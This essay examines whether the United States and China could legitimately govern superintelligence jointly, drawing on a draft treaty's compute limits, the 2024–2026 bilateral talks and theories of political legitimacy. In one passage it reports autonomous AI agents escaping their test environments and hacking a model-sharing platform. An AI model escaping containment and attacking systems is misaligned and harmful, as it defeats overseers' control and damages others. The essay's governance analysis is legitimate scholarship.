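# Could the United States and China Legitimately Act as Joint Stewards of Superintelligence?

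## The question, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but most of the companies that might are American or Chinese. Some proposals for keeping the technology under control would put the US and Chinese governments jointly in charge. Whether such a plan would work is a separate question from whether it would be legitimate, meaning whether the two governments would have a right to make these decisions for everyone else.

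Joint stewardship is the most favourable description of the arrangement. A steward holds power over a dangerous technology on behalf of others and has duties to them. If the United States and China alone made the binding decisions (a duopoly), they might do so purely to protect themselves or to keep the profits, and recognise no duty to anyone else. Anyone who calls them stewards is claiming that they act on behalf of others, and needs to defend that claim.

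### Three powers a duopoly might claim

How strong a defence joint stewardship needs depends on what the United States and China want to control. At the modest end, they could restrain their own developers. Both governments already have authority over companies on their soil, and two states may bind themselves by treaty without other states' permission. Other states might still lose something, since slower labs in California or Hangzhou could mean later drugs and higher software prices in Kenya too, but they would not be taking orders from Washington or Beijing.

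Forbidding others to build superintelligence means giving orders, perhaps to a government that never agreed to take them. The obvious justification is that if a badly made superintelligence could kill people everywhere, a project in any one country threatens all the others, which gives them some claim to stop it. That argument may well be right, but it leaves open why Washington and Beijing in particular should judge how great the danger is and where the ban begins.

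Deciding what a finished superintelligence does, and for whom, requires still more justification. The danger it poses can justify keeping it from doing harm, but doesn't determine who should get the medicines it designs or whose army should get the weapons. Governments can also lift a mistaken ban, whereas a settlement that two states imposed with the help of a superintelligence might be very hard for anyone to undo.

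### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most concrete proposal so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article, with commentary and precedents. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt AI development short of superintelligence until researchers knew how to proceed safely, which might take decades.

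The halt works mainly through limits on training, the computing-heavy process that produces an AI model. The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they may do as they like.

The upper limit would ban new training at a scale that companies had already passed when the draft came out. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites.

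This is a prohibition, and it applies to the two leading powers as well as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list a separate idea among the alternatives, a joint project in which Washington and Beijing build superintelligence together. They reject it for now because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and putting governments in charge would not change this.

An Executive Council would govern the halt, with the United States and China as its two initial members. Scher and colleagues expect that it may expand to include other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks that let each party verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Membership of the wider coalition is open, and the aim is for nearly every country to join, though joining would not bring a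 seat on the Council.

Scher and colleagues' reason is that decision-making power over the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". No halt can succeed without the United States and China, so the agreement has to accommodate their interests. They also argue that the agreement will be most responsive and flexible if few parties have to consent to changes. This argument has some merit. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run about 80 times smaller would reach the same capability after four years, and a threshold set cautiously at signing would be dangerously high. The research restrictions are meant to stop this trend, but if they partly failed, the limits would have to be lowered quickly, and amending a treaty is slow when 190 governments must agree.

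Both are reasons about what will work. The first explains why Washington and Beijing must take part. It doesn't explain why others should be left out, since a state can be indispensable to a bargain without being entitled to settle the terms for everyone. The argument from speed also has a drawback. The thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect, so a state might accept one limit when it joins and later face a stricter one that it had no vote on.

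The draft also shows how restraining one's own developers leads to forbidding others. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–China pact that left the rest of the world free would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These estimates are rough and a year old, but if they are close to right, a pact that binds only its two signatories would only delay development, and a lasting halt would have to be global. The draft therefore includes measures against outsiders, ranging from export controls and sanctions to disrupting a project.

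The draft does not specify who would decide what a finished superintelligence is for. Nobody has to decide while the halt lasts, but the halt is supposed to end, and Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one of the conditions for ending it. They also warn that anyone who built an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A council that had governed the halt for 20 years would be hard to exclude from the decision about what came next.

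The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) likens the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany, or the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. This comparison, the institute's favourite, suggests something narrower than stewardship. Members of such an alliance fight for their own survival and need not claim to act for anyone else, and the alliance lasts only as long as the threat. But the draft treaty does claim to act for others in places. Its first article denies non-members access to the most dangerous chips and activities for the safety of the parties "and of all life on Earth". Self-defence may be enough to justify two states in restraining themselves, but when they act in the name of all life on Earth, they are claiming to be stewards and take on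 the duties of stewards.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures between governments. American and Chinese officials have been discussing measures of roughly that kind since 2024.

### The talks, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology sector. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this brief statement, which covered a narrow point but was a shared commitment about AI by both heads of state.

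The subject then received little attention until the spring of 2026. In April the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack, and concern rose in both capitals. When President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of intergovernmental talks on AI safety. Few details had come out by July, when *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported what some former American officials hoped to gain from the talks. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, wanted them because they give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chu no longer speaks for the government, and current officials may disagree. But her argument is for talking to a rival in order to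 watch it, and someone could accept it without wanting the two countries to govern anything jointly.

The September 2026 summit in Washington produced more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva. Late on 25 September, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and open a bilateral channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it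 was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what either side would then have to tell the other.

The new "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is about AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The phrase is Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. An executive order of 29 September then told US federal agencies to adopt it, though the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Nothing in the published results of the summit deals with superintelligence in the sense of machines far more capable than people. Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the new term, at least when speaking to others. Two months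 later, China's ambassador to the United Nations was still talking about "AI" in the English report of his speech.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and accounts of the meeting differ. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese version was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent was more specific, telling Voice of America that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If so, they took a large step by extending the Lima sentence from nuclear weapons to all military AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this commitment.

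The two governments have agreed to little that bears on the three powers. A hotline doesn't restrain any developer in either country. The governments have not agreed to forbid anyone else to build anything, and they have not addressed how a finished superintelligence would be used. The incident channel resembles something from the opening stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, but neither government has presented it as a step towards a halt.

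### What the two governments say about governing AI

Neither government claims to be a steward, jointly or otherwise. Xi came closest on 24 September, when he stood beside Trump at the White House and said, according to Roytburg, "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good." Although the remark mentions capability and responsibility together, one line of summit rhetoric is weak support for a theory of joint stewardship, and it does not suggest that other countries should defer to the two. Trump had posted that same morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

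The clearest official positions come from the day before, 23 September, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France had called the meeting after an incident in July. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a group of autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments that month and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

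Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump had similarly told the General Assembly the day before the 2026 meeting that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

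China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position. He called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have a larger say, and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He also criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to pick sides. He was presumably referring to American alliances and export controls, but the description would also fit a future pact between Washington and Beijing fairly well.

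Fu has been consistent about this. In December 2024 he told the Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*). In November 2026, after the Shenzhen meeting, he repeated this and spoke against using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty (Xinhua, 2026, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*). Some of this is an effort to win over other countries. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and it risks little by promising UN-centred governance while the United States is certain to block it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) more cautiously described China as "not opposed" to international oversight within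 a UN framework. Whether or not Fu's statements are sincere, any third state that wanted to resist a duopoly could quote them back to Beijing.

An American official could perhaps reconcile a duopoly with Kratsios's words by saying that a bargain between two sovereign states is not "global governance". That defence would cover a pact in which each side restrains its own companies, but it would be much harder to apply to a council that sets training limits for the whole world, including American companies. China might find the institute's draft easier to reconcile with its own statements than the United States would, because the draft's Council can admit new members and the coalition is meant for everyone. The United States would have to accept the halt, and Kratsios has told the Security Council that Washington sees no reason for one.

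## What it would take for stewardship to be legitimate

If Washington and Beijing changed their minds and set up a council like the one in the institute's draft treaty, governments would disagree about whether it was legitimate, and they might not mean the same thing by the word. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate two senses. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It has sociological legitimacy, or recognition, if people widely believe that it has this right. People who argue over whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll wouldn't settle.

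If a frightening accident led 150 governments to recognize a council as legitimate, they could still be mistaken, for instance because the two powers had lied about the accident. A council could also meet every reasonable standard of legitimacy and still face general hostility.

A lawful treaty would not settle the question either. A dictator's signature can bind his country under international law, but a government with no right to rule its own people can hardly pass that right to an international body. Obedience is also not enough, since an occupying army may keep the streets safe and enforce its curfew without any right to be there. Philosophers call this kind of power de facto authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes from authority in the normative sense.

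Justice is harder to separate from legitimacy. An elected parliament can pass an unfair tax without losing its right to govern, so an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can be just without being legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, while Philip Pettit thinks that a state can impose a just social order in the wrong way and therefore be illegitimate. If Pettit is right, two governments could distribute the benefits of a superintelligence fairly without having the right to distribute them.

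People who write about AI often miss these distinctions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, describes theorists who confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency.

A right to rule matters most when somebody disagrees with a rule. If any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, Brazil has a reason not to build one whether or not the council forbids it. The council would need authority if it limited training to 10^23 operations and Brazil's own scientists thought 10^25 was safe. If the council were legitimate, Brazil would have a reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct, even though it thought the limit was too low. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. Club members who agreed to follow the club's rules have such a reason to follow even a rule they consider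 silly.

Other states may owe an institution less than obedience. Foreign governments should not interfere with a legitimate state, for example, but they don't have to obey its laws. A pact covering only American and Chinese companies might need only non-interference from third states, while a worldwide ban would need their obedience.

### A standard for international institutions

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, had in mind bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. They argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make an institution legitimate, because many of those states are tyrannies. Requiring every state's consent would be worse, since it would give each tyranny a veto. They also think it unrealistic to demand full global democracy, because there is no worldwide public used to debating common problems and no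 structure through which it could exercise control.

Their own standard includes the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They presume that an institution without this consent is illegitimate. Not every democracy has to agree, since a body that exists to restrain unjust wars doesn't lose its legitimacy when a democracy waging one objects. But signing the founding treaty once isn't enough, and they suggest that states might periodically reaffirm it.

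No halt can work without China, but China is not a democracy, so its consent adds nothing under this standard. An agreement between the two founders would therefore have the consent of only one democracy, and much of its legitimacy would depend on whether India, Japan, Brazil, Germany and others agreed and continued to agree. Chinese officials would presumably reject a standard that discounts their government's consent, which is a real weakness in a standard meant to appeal to people with different moral views.

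An institution must also not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. Buchanan and Keohane call this minimal moral acceptability, and the rights they list are physical security, liberty (including freedom from slavery) and subsistence. A council would fail this test if it kept up sanctions that it knew left people starving. Critics who said it also failed by keeping a superintelligence's medicines from poor countries would have to show that it owed people the medicines. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting.

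Comparative benefit is probably the condition that matters most for joint stewardship. States have reason to accept an international institution's rules mainly because it provides something they can't get otherwise. That reason weakens if another arrangement would provide significantly more, as long as the alternative is feasible, respects the same basic rights and would not be too disruptive to switch to. A duopoly must therefore be judged against the available alternatives. The same conduct by the two powers might easily meet this condition if the only alternative were an unrestrained race, but fail it if a wider council could run a better halt.

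The verdict can also change over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestrained race brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. A duopoly would cut this to 0.5%. A wider council would cut it to 0.3%, because fewer states would defy the council, but would take five years to negotiate. If the race continues during the negotiations, the total risk over 30 years is about 16%, compared with 14% under a permanent duopoly that starts at once. If that duopoly instead hands over to the council after five years, the risk falls to about 9.5%. On these numbers, a duopoly would satisfy the condition as a stopgap but might well fail it as a permanent arrangement. Stewards who refused to hand over would also raise doubts about their motives. As Buchanan and Keohane point out, leaders who could make an institution much more effective but won't do so are either incompetent or not serious about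 its purpose.

Institutional integrity means that an institution's actions roughly match its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme as one example of failure. The programme let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil, under supervision, to pay for food imports during the sanctions of the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most damning charge was that UN overseers had not followed their own procedures.

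They also presume that an institution is illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its goals. A two-member council would have this problem if each member could block action against its own companies, which are the ones most likely to build a superintelligence. Calling the arrangement stewardship makes integrity harder to achieve, because it holds the two governments to a higher standard.

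Outsiders have to be able to check all this. Accountability, as Buchanan and Keohane analyse it, requires standards for officials to meet, information about whether they meet them, and someone with the power to penalise them if they don't. Many institutions meet these requirements but answer to the wrong people. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A US–China council might end up in the same position, with each government watching the other closely but neither having to answer to other countries, such as Kenya.

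Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including whose interests count and who checks. Officials must justify their most important policies in public, and legislatures, journalists and campaign groups must have access to the information they need to respond. Persistently withholding this information is enough to create a presumption that an institution is illegitimate.

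However, a council restraining superintelligence would need to keep some secrets, since it could not reasonably publish a dangerous training method to explain why it had banned it. Buchanan and Keohane allow for such exceptions, describing the presumption in favour of transparency as very strong but rebuttable. The council could probably explain how it chose a limit without publishing the algorithms, and it could show the algorithms to inspectors from other countries. If it did neither, it would be hard to believe that safety was its only reason for secrecy.

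Minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity each strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy, but in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fall short on one or two and still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane give the case in which no feasible alternative exists, life without the institution would be grim enough, and there is reason to believe that it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Defenders of a duopoly would surely appeal to this exception, since the alternative could be extinction. They would still have to show that the two powers were willing to correct the duopoly's faults.

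The standard may be too lenient in one respect. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions that generally lack coercive power and need states' consent for their major actions. They consider the usual philosophical standard for states too strong for such bodies. A council with the enforcement powers in the institute's draft would be more like a government than the WTO is, so it should probably have to meet a higher standard.

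### Serving people or giving them a say

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a simpler account, in which consent is not a general requirement. *The Problem of Authority* revisits the question of how it could ever be right to subject one's will to someone else's. Raz answers that authority exists to serve the people under it, a view he calls the service conception. Its central part, the normal justification thesis, holds that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to it by accepting the first's directives as binding than by acting on its own judgement.

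Kenya's government, for example, already has good reason to protect Kenyans from a dangerous superintelligence. If it would protect them better by treating the council's limits as binding than by setting its own, the council has a claim to authority over Kenya on this subject. Kenya should then follow the council's limits instead of its own calculation. If it treated them as only one more consideration, it would lose the benefit of the council's better judgement whenever Kenya and the council disagreed.

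Raz adds that the subject must be one on which getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. Marriage fails this condition, since few people would want an expert to choose their spouse, even though people sometimes choose badly. A safe limit on training plausibly meets it. How a country should use the wealth from a superintelligence is more like marriage, because its people have a strong interest in choosing for themselves, even if they choose badly. So Raz's account might give the two powers authority to forbid superintelligence without giving them authority over its use. Scherz, who applies the service conception to states and international institutions, asks whether sovereignty puts some subjects entirely outside their authority.

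Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, which criticises Raz, describes a further condition, knowability, which requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. An authority that serves its subjects well in ways they could never discover would fail this condition.

Many critics object that Raz leaves out a special bond between rulers and ruled. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. In reply to such critics, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create this bond. If authority does require one, the United States and China would struggle to show it. Most Kenyans, for example, have never agreed to obey either government and don't belong to either political community.

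Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, two political scientists at Stockholm University, argue in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* (2023) that good results are not enough to make the governance of AI legitimate, because somebody has to decide which results are good and which risks are worth taking. In their view, the process for deciding this must be at least minimally democratic, giving those affected an opportunity to take part as equals.

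Erman and Furendal compare the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal guidelines. Both aim at much the same values, such as fairness and reliability, and Microsoft's guidelines might have more influence. But the Act can be traced back to European citizens through what they call a chain of legitimacy. Citizens directly elect some institutions, and these authorised bodies give others a mandate for narrower tasks. Nobody outside Microsoft gave the company such authority.

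The distinction between authorised and mandated bodies is useful for judging a council. An authorised body sets the overall goals and makes the coercive rules, while a mandated body carries out policies and makes administrative decisions. If legislatures agreed on a halt and a formula for adjusting it, they could perhaps delegate the adjustments to a small technical council, but they could not let that council decide a superintelligence's purpose. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, warn that concentrated control by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies, and they call for structures that let those affected by AI influence its regulation.

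A defender of the duopoly could object that it is unfair to hold two powers to a standard that hardly anyone meets. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) itself concludes that much of today's global AI governance lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. The objection is reasonable for the present, but it is less persuasive for an arrangement that might last decades, because the two powers would have time to let others in.

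### The silent stewards

A thought experiment shows where the three accounts disagree. Suppose two states order everyone else to keep AI training below a certain limit and enforce this for thirty years. They consult nobody and explain nothing. Suppose also that they are right about the danger, and that without them somebody would have built a superintelligence that killed most people alive.

This goes a long way towards justifying what they did, but being justified in using force is different from having a right to rule. A stranger who drags a drunk man off a railway line does the right thing without gaining any authority over him. An emergency also becomes a weaker excuse for not consulting anyone as the years go by.

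By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the stewards do much better than no restraint at all. But outsiders can't tell whether a wider council would have done better, or whether the two states obey the limit themselves. Their refusal to explain creates a presumption against them, and they have shown no will to correct anything, so the exception for grim circumstances doesn't help them.

Raz's account is at first more favorable to the stewards, because other states did in fact do better by obeying. But those states could not have known it. Thirty quiet years look the same from Nairobi whether the stewards prevented a catastrophe or none was ever coming. If legitimate authority requires that its subjects can know they do better by obeying, silence is enough to defeat the stewards' claim. If it doesn't, the stewards had an authority that nobody else had good grounds to accept. On Erman and Furendal's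 account, the stewards fail for the simpler reason that nobody else took part in deciding what counted as a catastrophe, or whether preventing it was worth thirty years without the cures that a safe superintelligence might have found.

If the stewards published their reasons, with enough evidence for outside scientists to check them, that could be all Raz requires, and the stewards might have full authority over training limits although nobody voted for them. Buchanan and Keohane would no longer presume the stewards illegitimate because of secrecy, but would still want the consent of democracies. Erman and Furendal's view would hardly change. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they argue that companies can be "agents of democracy" by promoting values such as transparency, but that this does not authorise them to decide on anyone's behalf. The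 same reasoning applies to two governments that publish their reasons and evidence.

The stewards might claim that they already have consent, since nobody objected for thirty years. Silence can count as consent at a board meeting, when the chair proposes a date and asks for objections. But the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that everyone must understand silence in this way and that the consequences of dissent must not be too harsh. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, imagines a window washer swinging in and making the same proposal. The board's silence would not then be consent, because he had no standing to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both arguments and replies that a proposal might still create authority where none exists yet, if the proposer invites objections and nobody has reason to fear making them. The silent stewards met neither condition, because they invited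 no objections and their armies gave others reason to fear making them.

Suppose instead that most countries sign a treaty. The value of their signatures depends partly on what would have happened to them if they had refused. David Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man who was carried onto a ship and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board hardly amounts to accepting the captain's authority. But people often make binding commitments out of fear. They buy health insurance because they are afraid of illness, and soldiers surrender so that the enemy won't shoot them.

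Surrendering obliges a soldier to stop fighting, but it doesn't give the victor a right to govern him for thirty years. A country that joined because it feared superintelligence would be roughly like someone buying insurance, while one that joined because it feared losing access to chips would be closer to the soldier. The United States and China would find it hard to separate these cases, because their own companies are the most likely to create dangerous superintelligence.

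The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, he holds that institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states consent to them after fair negotiation, provided that the institutions don't systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. Others should respect a refusal based on reasonable disagreement, but not an unreasonable or irrational one. This would stop a reckless government from vetoing measures that keep everyone safe. It would also give great power to whoever decides which refusals are unreasonable, and in a duopoly that would be the two governments seeking the others' consent.

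Finally, other states would need a real chance to remove the stewards, for example by a two-thirds vote every five years. Accountability requires a sanction like this. Raz does not require it, although rulers who can lose their position have more reason to keep serving people well. It would also bring the arrangement closer to what Erman and Furendal want, though being able to remove the stewards falls short of having an equal share in setting their goals.

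Much depends on whether other governments could really vote the stewards out. If the two powers employed all the inspectors and controlled all the chips, removing them would end the halt, and few governments would dare to vote for that. Somebody else would have to be ready to take over the inspections. And if the stewards had secretly built a superintelligence, they could probably ignore the vote.

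### Five tests

A council that persistently violated basic human rights would be illegitimate whatever else it did. The three accounts also suggest five tests, which should apply more strictly the more the two powers want to control.

- Consent: do democratic states agree to the arrangement, could they have afforded to refuse, and can they change their minds later?
- Benefit against alternatives: does it do at least about as well as any other arrangement that states could realistically reach, including a duopoly that admits more members over time?
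- Integrity: do the two powers keep their own rules, even when this hurts their own companies and armies?
- Accountability: can outsiders find out what the stewards are doing, challenge the standards for judging them, and replace them without ending the protection?
- Inclusion: do the people who have to live with the decisions have a share in making them, especially decisions about who benefits?

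## Special responsibilities of great powers and the nuclear precedent

Defenders of a duopoly could reply that these tests are too strict, because states have never equally shared the work of keeping the world safe. International society assigns some states special responsibilities, which are duties that other states don't have and that come with matching privileges. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, have a special duty to keep the peace and can veto the Council's decisions. If the danger of war justifies a special role for a few strong states, the danger of superintelligence might justify one too.

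### Where the status comes from

The international relations scholar Hedley Bull gave an influential account of great powers in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Morris, in *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, quotes its three conditions: great powers are comparable in status, so they form a kind of club; they are in the front rank of military strength; and other states, as well as their own leaders and peoples, recognise them as having "certain special rights and duties". On this account, even the world's strongest state would not be a great power unless other states recognised it as one.

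Morris, drawing on the political scientist Ian Clark, argues that great powers must recognize one another as equals and that the remaining states must recognize them all. A summit between the American and Chinese presidents could at most achieve mutual recognition between the two powers.

In *Great powers and outlaw states*, the legal scholar Gerry Simpson (2004) describes how a legal order based on the equality of states has made room for great powers since the early nineteenth century. Simpson calls the result legalised hegemony. *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* again defines this as a powerful elite of states whose superior status minor powers recognise "as a political fact" that gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Minor powers can recognise this status without approving of it. Peru, for example, might accept the veto as a condition of having a Security Council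 at all, and still think that no state should have one.

The main opponent of these accounts is Kenneth Waltz, who held that the strongest states manage international affairs simply because they have a large stake in them and the means to act. In the chapter *Nuclear proliferation* of their book *Special Responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) examine nuclear weapons because Waltz's view should be most likely to hold there. They conclude that even in this case, special responsibilities "cannot just be unilaterally asserted by powerful states", and that the states to which a claim is addressed must recognise it.

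Walt (2013), in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, is not fully convinced. He argues that capability is still the most important factor in whether a state can even contemplate a special role, and that Washington and Moscow may have cut their nuclear arsenals to save money and steady their relations rather than because they accepted a duty. He may well be right about their motives. If talk of special responsibilities is mostly a cover for self-interest, the United States and China can't use it to show that they have a right to rule as stewards.

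Bull, Simpson, and Bukovansky and her colleagues largely describe recognition, not normative legitimacy. Still, they all take the privileges of great powers seriously, and none of them allows a state to award itself that status.

### Roosevelt's policemen

The United States has previously considered running the world's security with one partner. In August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed to Winston Churchill that their two countries act as the world's policemen after the war. According to Morris, the reasoning was that the two could dominate the peace settlement and suppress aggression. Roosevelt opposed Churchill's wish for an international organisation, at least until the policemen had had some time to work.

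By the following spring there were four policemen, with the Soviet Union and China added. Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that they would "impose peace" and that everyone else should disarm, with small powers allowed nothing more dangerous than rifles. He acknowledged that this was peace by dictation but thought people would come to see its benefits. He also liked to stress that the policemen would be trustees, partly as public relations, to soften the look of four armed states in a disarmed world. The language of stewardship is thus at least 80 years old.

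Roosevelt's advisers disliked the plan. Sumner Welles thought it ignored the national pride of smaller states and the legitimate responsibilities of their governments. State Department planners thought a council of four that answered to nobody was too top-heavy. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, warned that small nations would resent being handed a finished document to take or leave. By August 1944 the American blueprint had an assembly of all members and an eleven-seat council, with elected states alongside the great powers. Morris argues that the leaders had come to see that their success in keeping the peace depended on other states' recognition as well as on their own strength and unity.

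This was still a hierarchy. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts that when all the members met in San Francisco in 1945, a group led by the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, tried and failed to limit the veto. The smaller states could accept the veto or have no organisation that included the great powers, so they signed on terms they would not have chosen.

The Charter they signed still differs from Roosevelt's first idea. In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the members "confer on the Security Council primary responsibility" for peace and security, and agree that the Council "acts on their behalf". The smaller states thus give the responsibility to the whole Council, which now has 15 members, and not just to the five with a veto. The Council must act within the purposes of the Charter and report to the General Assembly every year.

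The United States and China hold only two of the Security Council's 15 seats, so Article 24 gives them no joint authority. The Council could perhaps authorize them to run a halt on superintelligence. That would take nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia, and the two powers would then be carrying out a task set by others. The institute's draft treaty has an Executive Council of two, which makes it closer to Roosevelt's 1941 idea than to the Charter, although it leaves room for more members.

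### From a duty to a right to command

A defender of the duopoly might say that there is no time for all this, and argue directly from what the two powers can do:

1. The United States and China can prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence.
2. No other states can.
3. States that alone can prevent a catastrophe have a duty to prevent it.
4. So the United States and China have a duty to prevent a dangerous superintelligence.
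5. So they have the authority to tell other states what they may build.

The first two premises are both about capability and are easy to confuse. Even if nobody can stop superintelligence without the United States and China, these two may not be able to stop it alone. But suppose both premises are true. The third is also plausible. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Morris quotes, thought that we hold great powers to a duty to look after the world because they do so much to shape it.

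The fifth step of the argument doesn't follow from the fourth. If a passenger falls ill on a plane, the only doctor on board has a duty to help. That duty doesn't give her the right to treat a passenger who refuses, or to order the pilot to land. She has to do what she can within her own authority, and try to persuade the patient or the pilot when the decision is theirs. In the same way, a duty to prevent a dangerous superintelligence would require the United States and China to restrain their own companies, share what they know about the danger, and try hard to get a treaty, but it wouldn't require other countries, such as Brazil, to obey them.

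If a duty brings with it whatever is necessary to fulfil it, the two powers may be allowed to stop Brazil in the extreme case where catastrophe is otherwise certain. But, like the stranger at the railway line, they would not gain a standing right to give orders. Brazil has a duty to prevent the catastrophe too. If its scientists sincerely disagree about which training runs are dangerous, the two powers' duty doesn't show that their judgement should prevail. On Raz's account, it could prevail if Brazil would do better by following their limits than its own. The two powers would have to show this separately, and owning most of the advanced chips doesn't show it.

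Few, if any, theorists of great powers take the fifth step on capability alone. Claude stops at the duty. Robert Jackson, another scholar Morris discusses, reasons that the states able to do the most harm and the most good are accountable to other states for their actions, which if anything gives those other states a claim on them. Waltz thought that strong states may be able to command but denied that any is entitled to.

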